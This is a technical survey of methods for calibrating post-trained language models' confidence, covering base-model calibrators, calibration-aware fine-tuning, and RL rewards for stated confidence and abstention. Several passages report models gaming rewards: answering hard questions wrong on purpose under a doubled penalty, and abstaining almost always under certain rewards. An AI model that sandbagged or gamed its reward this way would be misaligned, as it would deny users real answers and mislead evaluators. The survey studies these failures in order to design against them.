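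SupportCal therefore gives each disputed question a weight. If the base model gives its own choice a probability of 0.4 and the tuned model's choice 0.3, its support for the tuned model's choice is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. If the average support from other base models of similar size is 0.8, the question's weight is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Across twelve models on MedMCQA, average ECE was 0.051 with SupportCal, compared with 0.067 with DACA.

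A second successor, Dual-Align, uses the base model in two ways. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) converted each layer's activity into answer probabilities and compared the base and tuned models layer by layer. When the models agreed on the answer, their probabilities were also similar at each layer, and the main difference was that the tuned model was more confident at the end. When they disagreed, their probabilities diverged abruptly at a middle layer.

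Dual-Align, like DACA, matches the tuned model's final probabilities to the base model's. It also compares how evenly each model's support for the chosen answer is spread over the layers after the one where the two models diverge, and looks for a temperature that makes the tuned model's spread resemble the base model's. This second comparison gets more weight on questions where the models diverge more abruptly. The result is again a single temperature. The table shows ECE on MMLU.

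| Model | Untreated | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature from labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

For two of the models, Dual-Align did as well as calibration with labelled answers. DACA did much worse than calibration with labels in this comparison, although in its own paper it matched or beat it for most models. The DACA paper set a separate temperature for each of MMLU's 57 subjects from a small number of questions, which puts a method that depends on labels at a disadvantage.

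These methods need a fixed list of options, or P(True) as the measure of confidence in a written answer. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) handles written answers directly. It gives the tuned model's answer to the base model and measures confidence as the average probability the base model assigns to the answer's tokens. To save compute, a second version learns to convert the tuned model's last-layer activations into the base model's, so the base model needn't run each time.

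On TriviaQA, the full version lowered the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.173 to 0.031. On Natural Questions, whose questions come from real web searches, it lowered ECE only from 0.453 to 0.246, while setting the temperature using labelled answers lowered it to 0.046. The base model is evidently a good guide for only some kinds of question, and a developer without labels can't tell whether theirs are among them.

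### Preference collapse and further fine-tuning

Xiao and colleagues tried to repair calibration by training the model again. They attribute the loss of calibration to "preference collapse", which *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) had described for matters of opinion. If 70% of people prefer one reply to another, a model that only maximizes reward always gives that reply, and the minority view disappears. Xiao's team argues that the same collapse occurs on multiple-choice exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that answer is right.

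Calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on multiple-choice questions, with the loss computed only on the answer. This loss penalizes confident errors heavily, so training mostly lowers the model's confidence in wrong answers. A second version, RCFT, adds a penalty for calibration error and also trains the model to predict the text of the question, which raises accuracy further.

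The team trained four chat models, including Tülu 3 8B, on 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA. They tested the models on 2,000 other questions from the same sources and on 2,000 from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions not used in the training. The table gives averages over the four models, calculated from the paper's results.

| Method | ECE, same sources | ECE, ARC-Challenge | Accuracy, same sources | Accuracy, ARC-Challenge |
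|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.174 | 0.118 | 57.8% | 68.1% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.080 | 0.076 | 57.8% | 68.1% |
| CFT | 0.045 | 0.042 | 60.0% | 72.8% |
| RCFT | 0.083 | 0.075 | 77.9% | 72.2% |

CFT improved both calibration and accuracy, including on the unfamiliar questions. Judges liked the models' replies about as much as before. This is further evidence that preference training hadn't made the two incompatible in these models. He et al. had made a Llama model overconfident by training it on answer letters, but they trained it on a different task from the one they tested and started from a well-calibrated base model.

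The advantage over temperature scaling is less certain. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling had a slightly lower ECE than CFT for two of the four models. When the error is averaged over all four options instead of only the chosen one, temperature scaling also did better on the training sources (0.039 against 0.067). RCFT gained 20 points on those sources but only 4 on ARC-Challenge, fewer than CFT gained there, so most of what RCFT learned was specific to the sources.

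Xiao and colleagues conclude that RCFT pushed the models past the accuracy threshold above which, in their theory, some calibration error is unavoidable. They base this on an experiment that varied the weight of the calibration penalty. The results for the Llama model on the training sources were as follows.

| Weight of the penalty | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 0.088 |
| 0.4 | 84.1% | 0.154 |
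| 1 | 83.4% | 0.090 |
| 1.8 | 43.7% | 0.018 |
| Penalty only | 24.8% | 0.0002 |

A penalty weight of 0.4 made both accuracy and calibration worse, and a weight of 1 lowered accuracy by six points without lowering ECE. Calibration improved only when the model could barely answer the questions. If the model had reached a real limit, each loss of accuracy should have improved calibration. The Olmo 2 and Mistral models also lost accuracy at a weight of 1, with almost no change in ECE. These results show that the penalty is a crude way to improve calibration, but they don't establish where the threshold lies or that any of the models had crossed it.

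Xiao's team didn't test whether CFT makes a model less safe. It might, because fine-tuning a safe model for a special field can weaken its refusals, which is the problem *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) addresses. The paper's method copies the direction that represents refusal from the original safe model into the weights of the fine-tuned one, without further training. A developer who used CFT might also need a repair like this, and would then have to measure calibration again.

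## Rewarding honest statements of confidence

RLVR rewards right answers and ignores how sure the model is, so repairs such as temperature scaling have to undo something that the training encouraged. Developers can instead have the model state its confidence during training and make that statement part of the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with a short formula. After reasoning, the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. A program checks the answer and computes

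reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is the usual RLVR reward, and the second is the answer's contribution to the Brier score.

### Why honesty earns the most

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p × (1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the average reward is highest, at p², when the model states the true probability. Because p² grows with p, the model also gets the most reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 if the model states a confidence of 0.6 and 0.20 if it states a confidence of 1. A reward for correctness alone averages 0.60 in both cases, so it doesn't favor either stated confidence.

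Without the correctness term, a model could earn the highest possible score, 0, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, while an answer with an honest confidence of 60% would earn −0.24 on average. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier term alone, its calibration was perfect but its accuracy fell to zero.

The weight of the Brier penalty relative to the correctness reward also matters. If the penalty counts double, an honest answer earns p × (2p − 1) on average, which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. The model then gains by getting its harder questions wrong on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues observed this in a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters (*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, 2026). On the hard questions in one dataset, accuracy was 21.0% with the correctness reward alone,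 20.3% with the original formula and 9.6% with the doubled penalty. On a set of difficult math problems, accuracy fell to almost zero with the doubled penalty.

A logarithmic penalty has the same weakness because it grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a model scores higher by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below 65%. This doesn't always cause a collapse in practice. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with this penalty on ordinary factual questions, accuracy was only 2.6 points lower than with the Brier penalty.

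### Results inside and outside the training domain

Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model separately on HotpotQA and on mathematics problems with numerical answers. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so the model often had too little evidence. The table compares their method with ordinary RLVR.

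| Training | Accuracy, same domain | ECE, same domain | Accuracy, other domains | ECE, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: with confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: none | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics: with confidence reward | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

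After RLVR on HotpotQA, the model's ECE was 0.37, the same as its error rate, and its AUROC was 0.50. Both are what one would expect from a model whose stated confidence is always close to 100%. Its ECE fell during training only because its accuracy rose. In other domains, RLVR made ECE worse. The confidence reward raised AUROC to 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 in the other domains, so the stated confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. PPO-M and PPO-C had barely improved AUROC.

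Part of the gain could have come from the prompt, which also included an instruction to analyse doubts before stating a confidence. But the RLVR model's ECE on HotpotQA was still 0.34 with the same prompt, while the new model's was 0.09 without the analysis, so most of the gain came from the reward. A second 7-billion-parameter model, trained to judge the RLVR model's answers, came close on HotpotQA with an ECE of 0.07. In mathematics it had a better AUROC than the model trained with the confidence reward (0.78 against 0.67), but using it requires running another large model.

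The averages for other domains don't show that the model was underconfident on some datasets and overconfident on others. On CommonsenseQA, the HotpotQA-trained model was right 91% of the time and had an ECE of 0.30, so it must have been underconfident. On SimpleQA, it was right 12% of the time and had an ECE of 0.34, so it must have been overconfident. The model had learned to express doubt, but it didn't adjust its confidence enough for the difficulty of the new questions.

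Its higher accuracy in other domains came almost entirely from two mathematics tests. It scored 1.4 points below the RLVR model on TriviaQA and 0.3 points below it on SimpleQA, both of which test factual recall. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

A variant of the mathematics run seemed to lose much more accuracy in other domains, but most of this apparent forgetting was a formatting habit. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of analysing doubts before the reinforcement learning, and its accuracy in other domains afterwards was only 43.8%. When they read the replies, they found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt to warn against this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

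### The cost in accuracy

Later experiments found larger losses. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on mathematics with ordinary RLVR, with the formula from Damani and colleagues, and with their own version. The table shows averages across six mathematics tests.

| Model | Accuracy: RLVR | Accuracy: confidence reward | Accuracy: RL-ARC | ECE: RLVR | ECE: confidence reward | ECE: RL-ARC |
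|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Llama 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The formula may explain part of the loss. If an honest model has a chance p of solving a problem, its expected reward is p². Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore adds only 0.03, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. Under RLVR, either change adds 0.10. The best possible behavior is the same under both rewards, but the confidence reward gives the model less incentive to improve on problems it rarely solves, and the six tests include very hard competition problems.

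RL-ARC has the model state a second number, its confidence in its reasoning. For right answers, it penalizes a gap between the two numbers, and for wrong answers, it penalizes high confidence in the reasoning. These penalties also mean that the model gets the most reward by stating a confidence below the true probability. With both penalties at full weight, if an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the reward is highest at a stated confidence of about 0.48. This could help a model that is usually overconfident on unfamiliar questions, but some of the drop in ECE may come from the model lowering its stated confidence in general.

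In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trace the loss of accuracy to individual training steps. Training can lower an overconfident model's average confidence by making its confident replies rarer. If those replies are right more often than its less confident ones, right replies become rarer too. The researchers prove that, under this assumption, the step that improves calibration works against the step that improves accuracy, and they call the conflict "fundamental".

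Their remedy suggests that the conflict is avoidable. They train the reasoning and answer only on correctness, and the stated confidence only on calibration, so the model can lower its stated confidence without changing its answer. On five mathematics tests, this reduced Qwen3 8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128. Accuracy matched ordinary RLVR and was 4.3% higher than with the single combined reward.

Ma and colleagues also compare the stated confidence with the share of right answers among several replies to the same question. If five of eight replies are right, the target confidence is 0.625. This target is steadier than one based on whether a single reply is right, but it is the same for right and wrong replies, so they combine the two.

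### Confidence in a single decision

A program that filters content may read the probability the model gives its final label instead of asking the model to state its confidence as a number. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, by Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues in research at Amazon, used this probability to compare SFT and RLVR. They trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on either 500 commonsense questions or 500 requests that the model had to label "safe" or "unsafe". The table shows averages across the three models and both tasks.

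| Training | Accuracy, training datasets | ECE, training datasets | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 0.209 | 83.0% | 0.156 |
| SFT | 81.4% | 0.058 | 85.0% | 0.068 |
| RLVR | 84.1% | 0.150 | 87.9% | 0.115 |
| RLVR with adjusted label probability | 83.6% | 0.104 | 89.0% | 0.066 |

RLVR produced more accurate models than SFT, but they were much more overconfident. The models were already overconfident before training, giving their chosen label a probability above 0.99 in at least 94% of replies. RLVR can only reinforce replies the model produces, and hardly any of these expressed doubt. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) says that stated confidence has a similar problem, because it can improve only through values the model happens to sample.

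The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of training from that of reasoning, because the SFT models gave a label immediately while the RLVR models reasoned first. To see how reasoning affects the final token, Yaldiz and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that supported a different label. The model switched to that label in 92% to 100% of cases and usually gave it a probability near 1. The final token mostly copied the conclusion of the reasoning, so its probability was a poor guide to whether that conclusion was right.

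Their remedy trains the label with a cross-entropy loss, which favours calibration in ordinary SFT, and the rest of the reply with RLVR. The target is a probability of 1 for the chosen label if the answer is right, and an equal probability for every label if it is wrong. The equal target keeps the chosen label from becoming less probable than the others, which would make the decision contradict the reasoning.

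The targets build in some overconfidence, however. With K labels, the best probability for a choice that is right with chance p is

p + (1 − p)/K

For two labels and a 60% chance, that is 0.8. The method still reduced ECE on every dataset and never lowered average accuracy by more than about a point. On datasets outside the training data, it was as well calibrated as SFT and four points more accurate.

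### Rewards for right, wrong and "I don't know"

A model can also learn to withhold doubtful answers instead of attaching a number to every answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Under this scoring, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. For comparison, they trained another version with −1 for both errors and abstentions. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's average results on four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents.

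| Training | Documents | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Two outcomes | No | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three outcomes | No | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| None | Yes | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Two outcomes | Yes | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three outcomes | Yes | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Without documents, the three-outcome model gave about 6 fewer right answers per hundred questions than the two-outcome model, but 43 fewer wrong ones. On grade-school mathematics, which was not in its training data, it abstained on only 2.7% of problems and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training. Another model abstained on 91.3% of the same problems after being fine-tuned to say "I don't know" to questions it had failed.

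The size of the reward for abstaining determines how many wrong answers a model avoids and how many right ones it gives up. When Wei and colleagues raised the reward from 0 to 0.5, so that answering was worthwhile only with more than a 75% chance of being right, wrong answers on one test fell from 19.4% to 15.8% and right ones from 56.6% to 50.5%. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) adjusts the penalty for errors instead. It suggests a 100-point penalty for medical diagnosis, which makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 99%.

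Training can also get stuck on abstention. RLVR commonly samples a group of replies to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With the three-outcome reward, an abstention scores above the average whenever wrong replies outnumber right ones. Early in training this may hold for most questions, so the model can learn to abstain before it has learned to answer them. *KARL* (2026) calls this an "abstention trap". In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which experimented with search agents, a reward of just 0.05 for abstaining led a model to abstain 99.9% of the time.

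In research at ByteDance, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025, *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*) tried to train one model to abstain whenever its confidence fell below a user's chosen threshold. They put a random threshold in each training prompt and set the penalty for wrong answers to match. The threshold had little effect on the model's behavior, and the model abstained too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty. They then had the model state its confidence and averaged the reward over all thresholds, which gives the same reward formula that Damani and colleagues used. Software can then apply the user's threshold to the stated confidence.

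That version worked much better. After training on mathematics alone, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a calibration error on SimpleQA similar to those of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. By contrast, when Damani and colleagues used a fixed reward to train a model to abstain and then asked for its confidence in every answer, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31.

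### Dependence on a reliable verdict

All these rewards need a verdict on each answer, and the model learns to predict that verdict, right or wrong. If a checker rejects one in ten right answers, a model with a 90% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by stating 81%. Tan and colleagues warn that such errors can bias a model's confidence. The harm was greater in *TruthRL*, where Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged answers with a simple rule. The trained model then abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right. The rule probably rejected correct answers in unexpected wording, which made abstaining safer.

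Checking is harder still for advice or an essay, which can be partly right. Wu and colleagues trained a model to attach a confidence to each step of a mathematical solution, using only the final result as feedback. They report that these confidences separate right steps from wrong ones better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's do, but a mathematical solution ends in an answer that a program can check. If human approval replaced that check, the stated confidence would estimate the chance that a human judge approves, even for the wrong reasons.

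There is much less evidence about helpfulness and harmlessness. Damani and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration but not conversational quality or refusals. The safety datasets from Yaldiz and colleagues tested whether a model correctly labels other people's requests, not whether it refuses harmful requests itself. Developers could use the formula alongside harmlessness training and measure both calibration and harmlessness, since the formula doesn't require them to remove any safety data.
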